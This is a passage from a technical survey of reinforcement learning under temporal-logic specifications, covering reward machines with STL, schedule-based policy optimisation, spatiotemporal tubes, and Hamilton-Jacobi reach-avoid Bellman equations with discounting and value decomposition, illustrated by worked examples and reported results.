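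On a 16-by-16 grid with two alternative sequences, one much longer than the other, the distance-based reward again did far better than the reward that counts stages. The sparse reward also did well. Walls remain a problem for any guidance based on straight-line distances.

Deadlines make the automaton larger because it has to count steps. "Reach A within 15 steps", for example, needs a memory state for each step. *About Time* (2025) avoids listing the steps by adding clocks to reward machines, so that rewards can depend on the time between events. When delays can have any length, it either divides time into fixed units or uses an abstraction that encourages the agent to choose delays very close to whole numbers.

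### Reward machines with STL formulas

Two papers from 2026 combine reward machines with STL in opposite ways. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) design the machine by hand and use short STL formulas to trigger its transitions. They evaluate the formulas while the run is still in progress, so they compute lower and upper bounds on each formula's robustness. A transition can require the lower bound to exceed a threshold, so that nothing later in the run can undo the event that triggered it.

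In one task, a cart had to balance a pole, visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. The reward was 1 per step at first, 2 after the cart had visited A, and 10 while it was in B. Some agents stopped after A and collected 2 per step for the rest of the episode. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues described this behaviour with another formula,

$$F_{[100,200]}\,G_{[0,300]}\,(x<0),$$

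which is true if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. They ended the episode whenever it became true. All ten training runs then reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some of the runs without this rule stayed at about 800. Even 3,000 corresponds to only about 250 of the 500 steps in B.

In a second task, the agent had to fetch a key and open a door on grids of different sizes. On the largest grid, 12 by 12, it earned a mean reward of 0.979 with the machine and 0.197 without it. The spread of the results shows that the agent without the machine succeeded in one of its five training runs. On the 7-by-7 grid, both agents earned about 0.97.

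This approach guarantees neither equivalence nor sufficiency. The designer chooses the stages and their rewards, and a poor choice can produce an agent like the one that stopped after A.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) instead translates the formula automatically into an alternating timed automaton. Each "and" splits the current state into copies that must all succeed, while each "or" becomes an extra choice for the agent. Each copy has a clock and a share of the total weight, which starts at 1. The reward at each step is proportional to the weight in accepting states.

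Their example requires a robot to reach the region between 3 and 5 eventually and, whenever it leaves, to return within one time unit. They treat predicates as noisy, so a position 0.1 inside the boundary counts as inside with probability 0.6. Once the agent has declared that it has reached the region, all the weight is in an accepting state, and the next three observations have these effects:

| Position | Time since last row | Accepting | Waiting for a return | Failed | Reward |
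|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | – | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

In the first row, the robot counts as outside with weight 0.4. Half of that weight starts a countdown, and the other half stays accepting so that later departures can start their own countdowns. By the third row, the first countdown has reached 1.2, so the weight of 0.1 still in it fails. The 0.2 in the newer countdown is still within the time limit.

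Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. Few reach tasks can meet that condition, because each step before the goal lowers the return. With the reward factor of 0.1 from their example, a perfect run that takes 20 steps to reach the goal has a return of about 0.82.

They describe lower returns as lower bounds on the probability of success. This fails for some conjunctions because the weights average over the copies. For F A ∧ F B without discounting, a policy that always reaches A and never B has a return of 0.5 but never satisfies the formula. A policy that reaches both goals 40% of the time, and otherwise neither, has a return of 0.4. The agent prefers the first policy, so one part of the formula can again make up for another.

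The method still worked well in tests on five simulated systems, including a cart and several robot arms. The signal had to rise above 3, later fall below −3, stay between −6 and 6, and return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to either target. After 400,000 training steps, the new machines achieved perfect or nearly perfect satisfaction rates. The baselines, which used either a recurrent neural network or a record of 5, 50 or 500 past signal values, did much worse with the 30-step limit. Without it, they were competitive on one of the five systems.

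The comparison changes two things at once, because the baselines also received the formula's robustness as a reward at every step. Part of the difference may therefore come from summing robustness rather than from the memory. In a version without noisy predicates, satisfaction rates barely changed, but the runs usually had lower robustness.

The list of copies can grow without limit if many deadlines are active at once. Bozkurt and colleagues kept at most 50 entries and counted any further ones as failures.

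### Choosing the times first

The formula F[0,160] A ∧ F[0,160] B requires the agent to visit both A and B by step 160, in either order. An automaton can check this with about 485 memory states. It needs three states for each step from 0 to 160, to record whether the agent has visited neither goal, only A or only B, and two more for success and failure. Splitting the formula into stages to guide the agent is harder, because a reward for progress needs a current goal, and the formula doesn't specify which goal comes first or how long the agent can spend on it.

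Nested deadlines also make a specification harder to split into stages. In F[0,100](A ∧ F[20,60] B), the agent must reach B between 20 and 60 steps after a visit to A, so each visit to A opens a new window for reaching B.

In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) first choose a schedule, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120, and then train a policy to keep to it. Their method, Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization, rewrites F[a,b] p as "be in p at time τ", with τ between a and b, and G[a,b] p as "stay in p from a to b". It rewrites until as a combination of the two. In nested formulas, the inner times are relative to the outer ones.

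The schedule puts the subgoals in order. The agent's state includes the current step, the number of subgoals completed and a record of any safety violations. At each step, the agent receives a reward based on its margin for the current subgoal. It also receives 20 for completing a subgoal, another 20 for finishing them all safely, and a penalty for violations. The robustness of the whole run counts only at the end.

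The policy receives the schedule as an input, so one network learns to follow many schedules. PPO also trains a critic, a network that estimates future reward, and Meng and colleagues use its estimates to compare schedules before the robot moves. During training, they mix random schedules with ones that have high estimates and ones that worked well before. After training, the robot follows the schedule with the highest estimate.

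In one example, a four-legged robot must visit two regions and avoid an obstacle between them. The critic gives low values to schedules that put the first visit before about step 40, which is physically impossible, or put the two visits too close together. The remaining schedules form two groups, one for each order of visits, and the robot can carry out either.

The full method succeeded on 61.57% of tests with this robot and 86.46% with a simulated quadrotor, where most baselines stayed below 10%. The baselines had ten attempts per test and kept the one with the highest robustness, while the new method had only one attempt. On a simple point moving in two dimensions, the new method had a small advantage, with 87.53% against 84.11% for the window method of Aksaray and colleagues.

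Tests on the same simple system show which parts of the reward matter:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness only | 11.73% |
| Robustness and violation penalty | 46.85% |
| Robustness, penalty and progress bonus | 49.80% |
| Robustness, penalty and current-goal margin | 84.59% |
| Full method | 88.99% |

Removing memory also lowered the success rate. With the reward in the fourth row, it fell to 47.51% without the progress record and to 11.43% without either the progress record or the step count. Choosing schedules with the critic alone did worse than choosing them at random (53.79% against 80.33%), probably because the critic is unreliable early in training.

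In principle, a robot that follows one schedule satisfies the formula, but other schedules can also satisfy it. For example, visiting A at step 34 instead of 35 would still satisfy F[0,160] A. The implementation checks less than the formula requires in two cases. For a "stay" subgoal, it checks only the first and last steps, so a robot that leaves and returns in between gets full credit. For "until", it starts the safety check when the window opens, although the stated definition starts it at the beginning of the run. A robot can therefore earn the bonus for finishing without satisfying the formula. The reported success rates don't depend on this bonus, because they measure whether runs satisfy the STL formulas.

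Meng and colleagues exclude "or" and "always eventually" from their formulas, and they tested at most five time variables. They also have no proof that training finds the best policy.

### A moving region to stay in

Jagabathula and colleagues fix the timing before training. They replace the formula with a spatiotemporal tube, a region that moves and changes size over time. By definition, every run that stays inside the tube has a positive robustness score and therefore satisfies the formula. A run that leaves the tube may also satisfy it. For example, if the formula allows either of two intermediate targets, the tube goes through only one of them.

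The policy needs only the current state and the time, because the tube already contains the plan. For a ball-shaped tube with centre $c(t)$ and radius $r(t)$, the reward at each step is

$$k\big(r(t)-\lVert x_t-c(t)\rVert\big),$$

which is positive inside the tube, negative outside and largest at the centre. For a box-shaped tube, the reward adds up the margins in each dimension. This can give the wrong sign. With equal weights, a margin of 3 in one dimension and −1 in another give a total of 2, although the state is outside the box.

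Both versions also add up rewards over time, so an agent may leave the tube briefly if that brings it closer to the centre for long enough afterwards. Staying in the tube satisfies the formula, but maximizing the reward does not guarantee that the agent stays there. The method also does not ensure that a robot with limited motors can follow the tube.

Jagabathula and colleagues trained policies for three systems:

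| System | Time to build the tube | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | about 1 minute | about 1 hour |
| Cart and pole | about 25 seconds | about 15 minutes |
| Spacecraft | 0.91 seconds | about 15 minutes |

An earlier controller for the spacecraft computed each action from a formula in about a microsecond, but its actions required more force than the motors could supply. The learned policy stayed within the motors' limits.

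The cart had to swing its pole up from a hanging position within 5 seconds and keep it within 15° of vertical. It also had to hold one position from second 10 to 12 and another from second 18 to 20. It left the tube slightly during the first of these periods and then recovered. Jagabathula and colleagues report that the run still satisfied the formula, which is possible because staying in the tube is sufficient but not necessary to satisfy it. They present the recovery as an advantage over controllers that break down at the tube's edge, but acknowledge that even a brief exit near an obstacle could cause a collision.

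## Bellman equations for the best and worst moment

Most of the methods so far fit a robustness score into an algorithm designed for sums of rewards. The alternative is to change the Bellman equation so that the learner works directly with the largest or smallest margin. Control theorists used such equations before anyone combined them with reinforcement learning.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

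Hamilton-Jacobi reachability grew out of the theory of differential games, in which two players with opposing goals influence the same system. Here the players are the controller and a disturbance, such as wind. As Hirsch and colleagues describe it, an engineer chooses a function that scores trajectories, then computes a value function, which gives the best score the controller can secure from each state against the worst disturbance. If the value at a state is positive, the controller can complete the task from there, and if it is negative, the disturbance can prevent it. The controller can also be derived from the value function.

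The scoring functions for reach, avoid and reach-avoid are the robustness scores of F r, G q and q U r, respectively, with the arrival step included in the safety check. Hirsch and colleagues note that the robustness of any temporal logic formula can also serve as a scoring function.

The traditional method computes these values by solving a partial differential equation on a grid that covers the state space. With 100 grid points per variable, five variables require ten billion grid points and twelve require $10^{24}$. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, by Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, puts the practical limit at about five continuous variables. To handle more, *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, by Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), uses reinforcement learning.

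### Three equations without a discount

Suppose time moves in steps, each action has one outcome and the run never ends. Let $V(s)$ be the best score attainable from state $s$, and let $M(s)$ be the largest $V(s')$ among the states $s'$ the agent can move to next.

On a fixed run, the score at one step follows from the current margins and the score at the next step. The current margins don't depend on the action the agent is about to take, and a better score for the rest of the run never makes the total worse. The agent should therefore maximize the score of the rest, which gives:

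$$\begin{aligned}
\text{reach:}\quad & V(s)=\max(r(s),\,M(s))\\
\text{avoid:}\quad & V(s)=\min(q(s),\,M(s))\\
\text{reach-avoid:}\quad & V(s)=\min\big(q(s),\,\max(r(s),\,M(s))\big)
\end{aligned}$$

In the warehouse from the first section, let the goal margin be 1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, and let the safety margin be −1 in the hazard cell and 1 elsewhere. The hazard cell has value −1 whatever happens afterwards, so at the start the short route has value −1 and the detour has value 1. The robot therefore takes the detour, however long it is, without anyone having to choose a penalty.

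The avoid equation is now common in work on safety filters, which replace a robot's chosen action when that action would lead to failure. *CrossSafe* (2026) and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) both start from it.

### Why learners need a discount

The usual discounted Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any initial guess. The three equations above lack this property.

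Suppose the warehouse has a sealed room with no hazards and no way out. If every cell in the room has the same value V, the reach-avoid equation there becomes $V=\min(1,\max(-1,V))$, and every number from −1 to 1 solves it. The correct value is −1, because the robot can never reach the goal, but a learner that starts with a guess of 1 will never change it. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with a one-dimensional system, where a false solution can mark the wrong states as able to reach the target.

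A good initial guess avoids the problem. If we start from the smaller of the two current margins, n rounds of updates give the best score attainable within n steps. But a neural network starts from more or less arbitrary numbers, so the updates must be a contraction, meaning that each one multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most a fixed factor below 1. Any two guesses then converge to the same solution. Without a discount, the updates are not a contraction, because the guesses −1 and 1 for the sealed room always stay 2 apart.

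Fisac and colleagues introduced a discount for the avoid equation. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, still use it, in a version with disturbances. Without them it is

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,q(s)+\gamma\min(q(s),\,M(s)).$$

In 2021 Hsu and colleagues did the same for reach-avoid. They count negative values as success, so their equation has the opposite signs to this one:

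$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\min(r(s),q(s))+\gamma\min\big(q(s),\,\max(r(s),M(s))\big).$$

Dropping q gives the version for reach.

The quantity $1-\gamma$ can be interpreted as the probability that the episode ends at the current step, in which case only the current margins count. This interpretation is not always exact. The equation averages over ending and continuing before it takes the next minimum or maximum, so its solution can differ from the expected score of an episode that ends at random.

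The updates are now a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most D in any state, their values of $M(s)$ also differ by at most D. Taking a maximum with $r(s)$ or a minimum with $q(s)$ can't increase the difference, and multiplying by $\gamma$ reduces it to at most $\gamma D$. The first term is the same for both guesses, so it adds no difference. For a finite set of states and actions, Hsu and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this equation converges to the right values if it keeps trying every action in every state, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

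The learner can apply the update after every action, using only the current margins and its estimate for the next state. It doesn't need a complete episode or the exponential rewards used in 2016.

As $\gamma$ tends to 1, the first term disappears and the solution approaches the undiscounted value, but learning slows down. Reducing an initial error by a factor of 100 takes up to 44 rounds of updates at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 46,000 at $\gamma=0.9999$. Hsu and colleagues found that training converged extremely slowly when $\gamma$ started at 0.99. In several experiments they instead started $\gamma$ at 0.8 and halved its distance to 1 after every twentieth of the training, up to 0.999999.

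### Reading the sign of a discounted value

Consider a corridor in which the goal has margin 1, every other cell has margin −1, and the safety margin is always 1. The robot can reach the goal from every cell, so the undiscounted value is 1 everywhere. This value doesn't show which way the goal lies, so an agent that follows it may never reach it.

With the discount, let $V_k$ be the value k steps from the goal. At the goal $V_0=1$, and each further step gives

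$$V_k=-(1-\gamma)+\gamma V_{k-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad V_k=2\gamma^k-1.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ the value is 0.06 six steps from the goal and −0.04 at seven steps. The robot can still reach the goal from there, so reading a negative value as "unreachable" gives the wrong answer from seven steps onwards. With $\gamma=0.99$ the sign is first wrong at 69 steps, and with $\gamma=0.9999$ at 6,932. A discount factor close enough to 1 gives the right sign at any given cell, but no fixed discount factor below 1 does so for corridors of every length.

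The distance at which the sign changes also depends on the margins. If the cells outside the goal have margin −0.1 instead of −1, the value stays positive up to 22 steps away. If their margin is minus the number of steps to the goal, the value turns negative four steps away. Rescaling a margin on one side of zero doesn't change the task, but it changes which states count as solvable under the discounted value.

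Reach-avoid errors always go in this cautious direction. The smaller of the two current margins never exceeds the undiscounted right-hand side, so giving it extra weight can only lower the value. Hsu and colleagues prove that a positive discounted value guarantees the robot can reach the goal safely, and that raising the discount factor never removes a state from the set with this guarantee.

For avoid, the error from discounting can make an unsafe state look safe. A car that can no longer stop before it hits a wall has a safety margin of 1 until the impact and −1 from then on. The discounted equation gives it a value of $1-2\gamma^k$ when it is k steps from the wall, which at $\gamma=0.9$ is still positive seven steps before the crash. So a positive discounted avoid value doesn't guarantee that a crash can be avoided, although a negative value does guarantee a crash. A safety filter that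 relies on this sign needs a discount factor very close to 1, or some other check.

Discounting can also change which action looks best. This doesn't happen in the warehouse at $\gamma=0.9$, where the start's value of −0.14 has the wrong sign but the robot still correctly prefers the detour to the hazard. Suppose instead that a robot stands against a wall, 0.1 from the goal, with a goal margin of −0.1. The route around the wall takes 20 steps through cells with margin −1. At $\gamma=0.9$, the first cell on that route has value −0.73 and standing still has value −0.1, so the robot stays at the wall. At $\gamma=0.99$, the first cell has value 0.65, so the robot takes the route.

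### Discounting the margins instead

Li, Lee and colleagues found a way to discount without changing the sign. They multiply each margin by $\gamma^t$, where t is the step at which it occurs. A positive factor can't turn success into failure or failure into success. For a system without disturbances, their equation is

$$V(s)=\min\big(q(s),\,\max(r(s),\,\gamma M(s))\big).$$

The updates are still contractions, by the same argument as before. In the corridor, the value k steps from the goal is $\gamma^k$, which is always positive. The robot at the wall now goes around it even at $\gamma=0.9$, because the first cell on the route has value 0.14.

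| State | No discount | Hsu and colleagues, γ = 0.9 | Discounted margins, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps from the goal | 1 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 7 steps | 1 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| 20 steps | 1 | −0.76 | 0.12 |
| Sealed room | anything from −1 to 1 | −1 | 0 |

The last row shows a drawback of discounting. A state from which the robot can stay safe but never reach the goal has value 0, and distant solvable states have values just above 0. At 100 steps and $\gamma=0.9$, the learner must distinguish 0.00003 from 0. Li, Lee and colleagues found that small discount factors made the learned sets too cautious because of numerical errors. But small factors also led the robot to reach the target sooner and guaranteed that the value function changed gradually from state to state, which seemed to speed up learning. The team chose 0.95 for their two experiments.

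Li, Gong and Herbert (2025), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, extended the idea to continuous time. They proved that, for any positive discount rate, the discounted value identifies exactly the states from which the controller can complete a reach-avoid task under the worst disturbance. They also proved that the updates are a contraction.

A third group worked on the reach task in 2026. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) start from an existing value function that discounts margins and derive a Bellman equation for it. Written for single steps, with positive values for success, it becomes

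$$V(s)=\max(r(s),\,\gamma M(s)).$$

In continuous time, their operator also includes the margins between updates, so a robot that crosses the goal halfway through an interval gets credit for it.

The two papers just described achieved both a contraction and the exact reachable set in one Bellman equation, although El-Hajj and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that earlier work achieved only one or the other. The two papers did so for reach-avoid, which includes reach as the case where the safety margin is large everywhere. El-Hajj and colleagues do contribute a version with a deadline, and a proof that its computable approximation approaches the exact solution as the time step shrinks and the set of candidate controls becomes finer.

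El-Hajj and colleagues give two definitions of the reachable set, one that includes states of value 0 and one that excludes them. Only the second works over an endless run, because unreachable states have value exactly 0. In the avoid problem, a state k steps from an unavoidable crash with margin −1 has value $-\gamma^k$, and every safe state has value exactly 0, so a small error in a neural network can change the sign of the value anywhere in the safe region.

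El-Hajj and colleagues ran small experiments on two systems. The first was a point whose acceleration the controller sets. The point can reach the target from everywhere given unlimited time, so there was no boundary that discounting could misplace. The second was a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer. It had to avoid a disc, and the boundary the network learned closely matched a reference solution. In both cases, training used a known model of the system to simulate every candidate action. They leave reach-avoid to future work, along with the question of whether training with a neural network always converges.

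### What learning with these equations achieved

Hsu and colleagues compared their equation with an ordinary sum of costs. A particle moved upwards at constant speed, steering left, right or straight on, and had to reach one box without hitting three others. The sum-based learner received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty for a collision. Over 50 training runs, the reach-avoid learner ended with a higher success rate than the sum-based learner when the penalty was 1, and learned much faster when the penalty was 0.1. Even with the better penalty, the sum-based learner often steered close to the obstacles.

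They then replaced the obstacles with two thin ones. The reach-avoid policy succeeded from every position where success was possible, except a few near the upper edge of that region. The learner that used sums failed to get round the obstacles from the central region below them, even when a collision ended the training episode.

The two learners differed in more than their equations. The reach-avoid learner received distances to the target and the obstacles, while the other received no signal until it reached the target or hit an obstacle. The reach-avoid learner also used a discount factor of 0.9999, compared with 0.95 for the other. An outcome 50 steps away keeps 99.5% of its weight at 0.9999 and 8% at 0.95. The experiment shows that the new equation works without a tuned penalty, but some of its advantage may come from the denser signal and the higher discount factor.

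The learned values were also less reliable than the theory suggests. An exact solution of the discounted reach-avoid equation never wrongly predicts success, but a neural network only approximates one. Hsu and colleagues reported false successes, in which the network predicted a safe arrival but the learned policy failed to achieve it. The false-success rate was 6.6% for the Dubins car with a high turning rate, 7.9% with a low one, and 20% for a simulated lunar lander with six state variables.

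To correct for this, they simulate the learned policy from a state and check whether it succeeds before relying on the network's prediction. With an accurate simulator, this eliminates false successes by construction. The car's false failure rates were then 4.8% and 2.5%.

Li, Lee and colleagues tested their version on larger systems: a two-drone race with 12 state variables and a highway overtaking task with 10. They compared it with constrained reinforcement learning methods, which maximize a sum of rewards subject to limits on violations.

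| Starting states | Task | New method | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as solvable by the new method's network | Drones | 88.9% | 62.8%, 80.1% |
| | Highway | 99.2% | 91.5% to 95.7% |
| Certified after training | Drones | 100% | 96.7%, 99.5% |
| | Highway | 100% | 88.5% to 94.5% |

The starting states favour the new method because its own network or policy selected them. Comparing the first and third rows is more informative. One in nine of the drone starts that the network marked as solvable still failed, although in theory its equation gives the exact set of solvable starts. The certification step removed those failures. It takes a small region around a starting state, bounds how far disturbances could push the run, and accepts the region only if the goal and safety margins stay positive within those bounds. Certification requires a model of the system, as do the simulations of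 Hsu and colleagues.

Li, Lee and colleagues tested the learned policy on real drones from 50 certified starts. It overtook the other drone from all 50, not counting a few crashes that they attributed to low batteries and tracking system failures.

### Adding costs and rewards

A reach-avoid value depends only on margins, so two safe routes with the same margins get the same value even if one uses more resources. Subtracting a penalty for resource use from a reward for arriving would bring back the weights and their trade-offs.

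Reachability can also handle this if we include the robot's remaining energy budget in its state, subtract the energy each action uses, and treat a negative budget as a hazard. The smallest initial budget from which the robot can complete the task is then the least energy the task requires, and saving energy cannot make up for failing to arrive.

*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, So and Fan, 2024) addresses this problem with RC-PPO, a method that draws on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. On simulated robots, RC-PPO's policies reached the goal about as often as those of existing methods, with up to 57% lower total cost.

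Rao and colleagues combine safety with an ordinary reward that the agent should collect for as long as possible. Without disturbances or chance, their equation is

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\min(R,q)+\gamma\min\Big(R+\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\ S(s,a)\Big),$$

where R is the reward for the current step and S is the discounted avoid value of the policy the agent is currently learning. The second minimum caps the value of future rewards at the safety value, so a plan with high rewards and a negative safety value looks bad however much it earns.

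The cap compares a sum of rewards with a safety margin, so their relative scales matter. If two plans earn 50 and 3 and both have a safety value of 2, the cap gives them almost the same value. Rao and colleagues rescale the safety margin to match the size of the returns, but the designer must then choose the scale. The safety value comes from the discounted avoid equation, so it can be positive shortly before an unavoidable crash. Rao and colleagues rely on its sign only in the limit as $\gamma$ tends to 1.

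S depends on the policy and also changes it, so the combined update need not be a contraction. Rao and colleagues therefore learn the safety value faster than the joint value, and they analyse convergence for finite sets of states and actions. In tests with neural networks on standard simulated control tasks, they report stable training and almost no safety violations afterwards.

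## Why splitting the score does not split the value

The Bellman equations for the best and worst moment cover reach, avoid and reach-avoid, but not the combined tasks reach-always-avoid and reach-reach. On any single run, the score of "A and B" is the smaller of the two separate scores. But learning separate value functions for A and B and taking the smaller value does not work. In a paper first posted in June 2025, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues explain why and prove two formulas that do work.

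### One run or two

Let $V(A)$ be the best score for A that the agent can attain from its current state. As in the last section, each action has one outcome. Every run the agent could choose satisfies

$$\min(\rho(A),\rho(B))\le\rho(A)\le V(A)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(\rho(A),\rho(B))\le\rho(B)\le V(B).$$

So no run scores more than the smaller of $V(A)$ and $V(B)$ on the combined task, and that includes the best run:

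$$V(A\wedge B)\le\min(V(A),V(B)).$$

The left side scores one run on both parts, while the right side can use a different run for each part. They are equal exactly when some run scores at least $\min(V(A),V(B))$ on both parts.

Suppose a robot can either stay where it is or cross a hazard to reach its goal:

| Run | Reach, F r | Avoid, G q | Reach-always-avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −1 | 1 | −1 |
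| Cross | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Best attainable | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each task alone has value 1, so the smaller of the two values is 1, but both runs score −1 on the combined task. The error is therefore 2, the largest possible when all margins lie between −1 and 1.

Splitting does work for "or". The best run for "A or B" is either the best run for A or the best run for B, so the value of "A or B" is exactly the larger of the two values. For "and", the smaller of the two values is also exact if the agent's actions can't change one of the parts, such as a margin at the current step.

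Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues give a counterexample for each combined task. In the first, someone wants to break a piñata with a bat while a friend holds it. From some positions, they can hit the piñata or avoid hitting the friend, but not both. In the second, a robotic boat has to deliver supplies to two islands side by side in a river. It starts far enough upstream to reach either island, but the current is too strong for it to cross from one to the other. The value for reaching each island alone is at least 0, but the reach-reach value is negative.

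When a task is impossible, maximizing robustness can also favour completing none of it over completing part of it. Suppose the islands are 100 metres apart and the margins are distances in metres. A boat that lands on the west island stays about 100 metres from the east one and scores about −100. A boat that drifts down the middle delivers nothing, but it misses each island by 50 metres and scores −50, so a learner that maximizes robustness prefers it.

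The leaking corner problem in temporal logic trees is the same inequality for yes-or-no answers.

### What happens to a policy that uses the smaller value

Sharpless, So and colleagues warn that confusing the two kinds of algebra can lead to safety failures. For example, suppose the robot in the table starts at a junction. One road leads to the place just described. The other leads to a place with a different goal, which the robot can reach safely with a goal margin of 0.5. The smaller of the two separate values is 1 on the first road and 0.5 on the second, so a policy that maximizes this minimum takes the first road, where every run scores −1. Better training would not help, because both separate values are already exact.

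In reach-reach, the smaller value can also mislead an agent halfway through a task it could finish. Suppose island B lies downstream of island A. The boat can visit A and then B, and it can moor anywhere, but it can't return upstream.

| Place | Margin for A | Margin for B | Value of reaching A | Value of reaching B | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Island A | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
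| Between the islands | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Island B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

When the boat is at A, it should go on to B. But the boat can't return to A once it leaves, so leaving lowers the smaller value from 1 to −1, and a policy that maximizes the smaller value stays at A forever. The value of −1 is correct for a boat that starts between the islands but wrong for one that has already visited A.

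### Reach-always-avoid as a reach-avoid task

Recall that F r ∧ G q is equivalent to q U (r ∧ G q). The first theorem of Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues turns this into a statement about values. Let $V_A(s)$ be the avoid value of state $s$, and define a new target margin

$$\tilde r(s)=\min(r(s),\,V_A(s)).$$

The reach-always-avoid value then equals the reach-avoid value for the target $\tilde r$ and the original safety margin $q$. Under this target, a state counts as a goal only if the agent can stay safe from there on.

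The proof splits the run at the arrival step $t$. For a given $t$, the score is the smallest of three numbers: the goal margin at $t$, the worst safety margin up to $t$, and the worst safety margin from $t$ onwards. The actions before $t$ determine the first two. The later actions affect only the third, so the agent can choose them separately to maximize it, and the maximum is $V_A(s_t)$. The two lists of actions form a single run because the second starts in the state where the first ends. The shortcut instead evaluates both tasks at the starting state, where the best runs for the two tasks may require different actions.

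Since the new task is an ordinary reach-avoid task, it has the usual Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\min\big(q(s),\ \max(\min(r(s),V_A(s)),\ M(s))\big),$$

where $M(s)$ is again the largest value among the states the agent can move to next.

Suppose a warehouse has two docks, and one of them is on a conveyor belt that carries the robot into a hazard.

| Place | Goal margin | Safety margin | Avoid value | New target margin |
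|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Dock on the belt | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| End of the belt | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dock on solid floor | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

From the open floor, the reach, avoid and reach-avoid values are all 2, and the best reach-avoid run ends on the belt. The new target margin rules out the belt, so the other dock gives the reach-always-avoid value of 1. In the earlier example, the robot must cross a hazard before it reaches the goal, so the correct value of −1 comes from the safety margin $q$ on the way there.

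*Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) describes the computation in three steps. The first computes the avoid value, ignoring the target. The second forms the new target margin, and the third solves the reach-avoid task. Existing methods can do the first and third steps. The paper also extends both theorems to systems with disturbances.

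Their application is drug dosing. In one model, a drug enters the blood, moves to the kidneys and leaves the body from there. The patient's total exposure in the blood must reach a therapeutic level, while the concentration in the kidneys must stay below a toxic level. A plan that satisfies only reach-avoid can meet the exposure target in a state where the blood still holds enough drug to raise the kidney concentration above the toxic level afterwards. The new target margin excludes that state because the state's avoid value is negative.

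### Reach-reach as three reach tasks

For reach-reach, let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the values of reaching each goal alone. The new target margin is

$$\tilde r(s)=\max\big(\min(r_1(s),V_2(s)),\ \min(r_2(s),V_1(s))\big).$$

A state belongs to the joint target if it is in one of the two goals and the agent can still reach the other from there. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues prove in their second theorem that the best attainable score for reaching the joint target equals the reach-reach value. A learner therefore has to solve three reach tasks, two for the separate goals and one for the joint target.

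The proof has two directions, and the first shows that the joint value is at least any run's reach-reach score. Suppose a run's best moment for goal 1 comes no later than its best moment for goal 2. At the earlier moment, $V_2$ is at least the margin for goal 2 that the run later achieves, so the joint target margin at that moment is at least the run's reach-reach score. The same argument works if goal 2 comes first.

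It can't be too high either. If the joint target margin at some state is $c$, the margin for one goal is at least $c$ there, and some continuation reaches the other goal with a margin of at least $c$. Joining the path to that state with this continuation gives a run that scores at least $c$ on both goals.

When the islands are in a line, the joint target margin is 1 at island A and −1 everywhere else. It is −1 at island B because the boat can't reach A from there. The reach-reach value upstream is 1, and the boat should go to A first. When the islands are side by side, neither has a positive joint target margin.

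### The policy needs memory, but the values do not

Both theorems use only the current state to give the value for an agent that has done none of the task. An agent that has already done part of the task needs more information. The boat at A has reached the joint target, but the reach-reach value is 1 there and −1 everywhere downstream, so this value function alone gives the boat no reason to leave.

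The two running numbers that Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues add to the state supply it. For reach-always-avoid, call the best goal margin so far $y$ and the worst safety margin so far $z$. They start at $r(s_0)$ and $q(s_0)$, and after each step

$$y_{t+1}=\max(y_t,\ r(s_{t+1})),\qquad z_{t+1}=\min(z_t,\ q(s_{t+1})).$$

For reach-reach, $z$ is instead the best margin so far for the second goal. To see why two numbers are enough, write the final score of a run as

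$$\min\big(\max(y,\ \text{best } r \text{ to come}),\ \min(z,\ \text{worst } q \text{ to come})\big).$$

The past affects this expression only through $y$ and $z$, and what can still happen depends only on the current state and future actions. Further detail about the past would therefore make no difference.

The proofs also construct the policies. In reach-always-avoid, if the agent stops pursuing the goal now and only stays safe from here on, its final score will be at least $\min(y,z,V_A(s))$. The policy follows the reach-avoid solution as long as the next step does not lower this bound, and otherwise takes the safest action. Along the reach-avoid solution, $y$ can only rise, while the overall safety score still attainable, $\min(z,V_A(s))$, can only fall. The smaller of the two therefore never rises again after its first drop, so the best time to switch is just before that drop.

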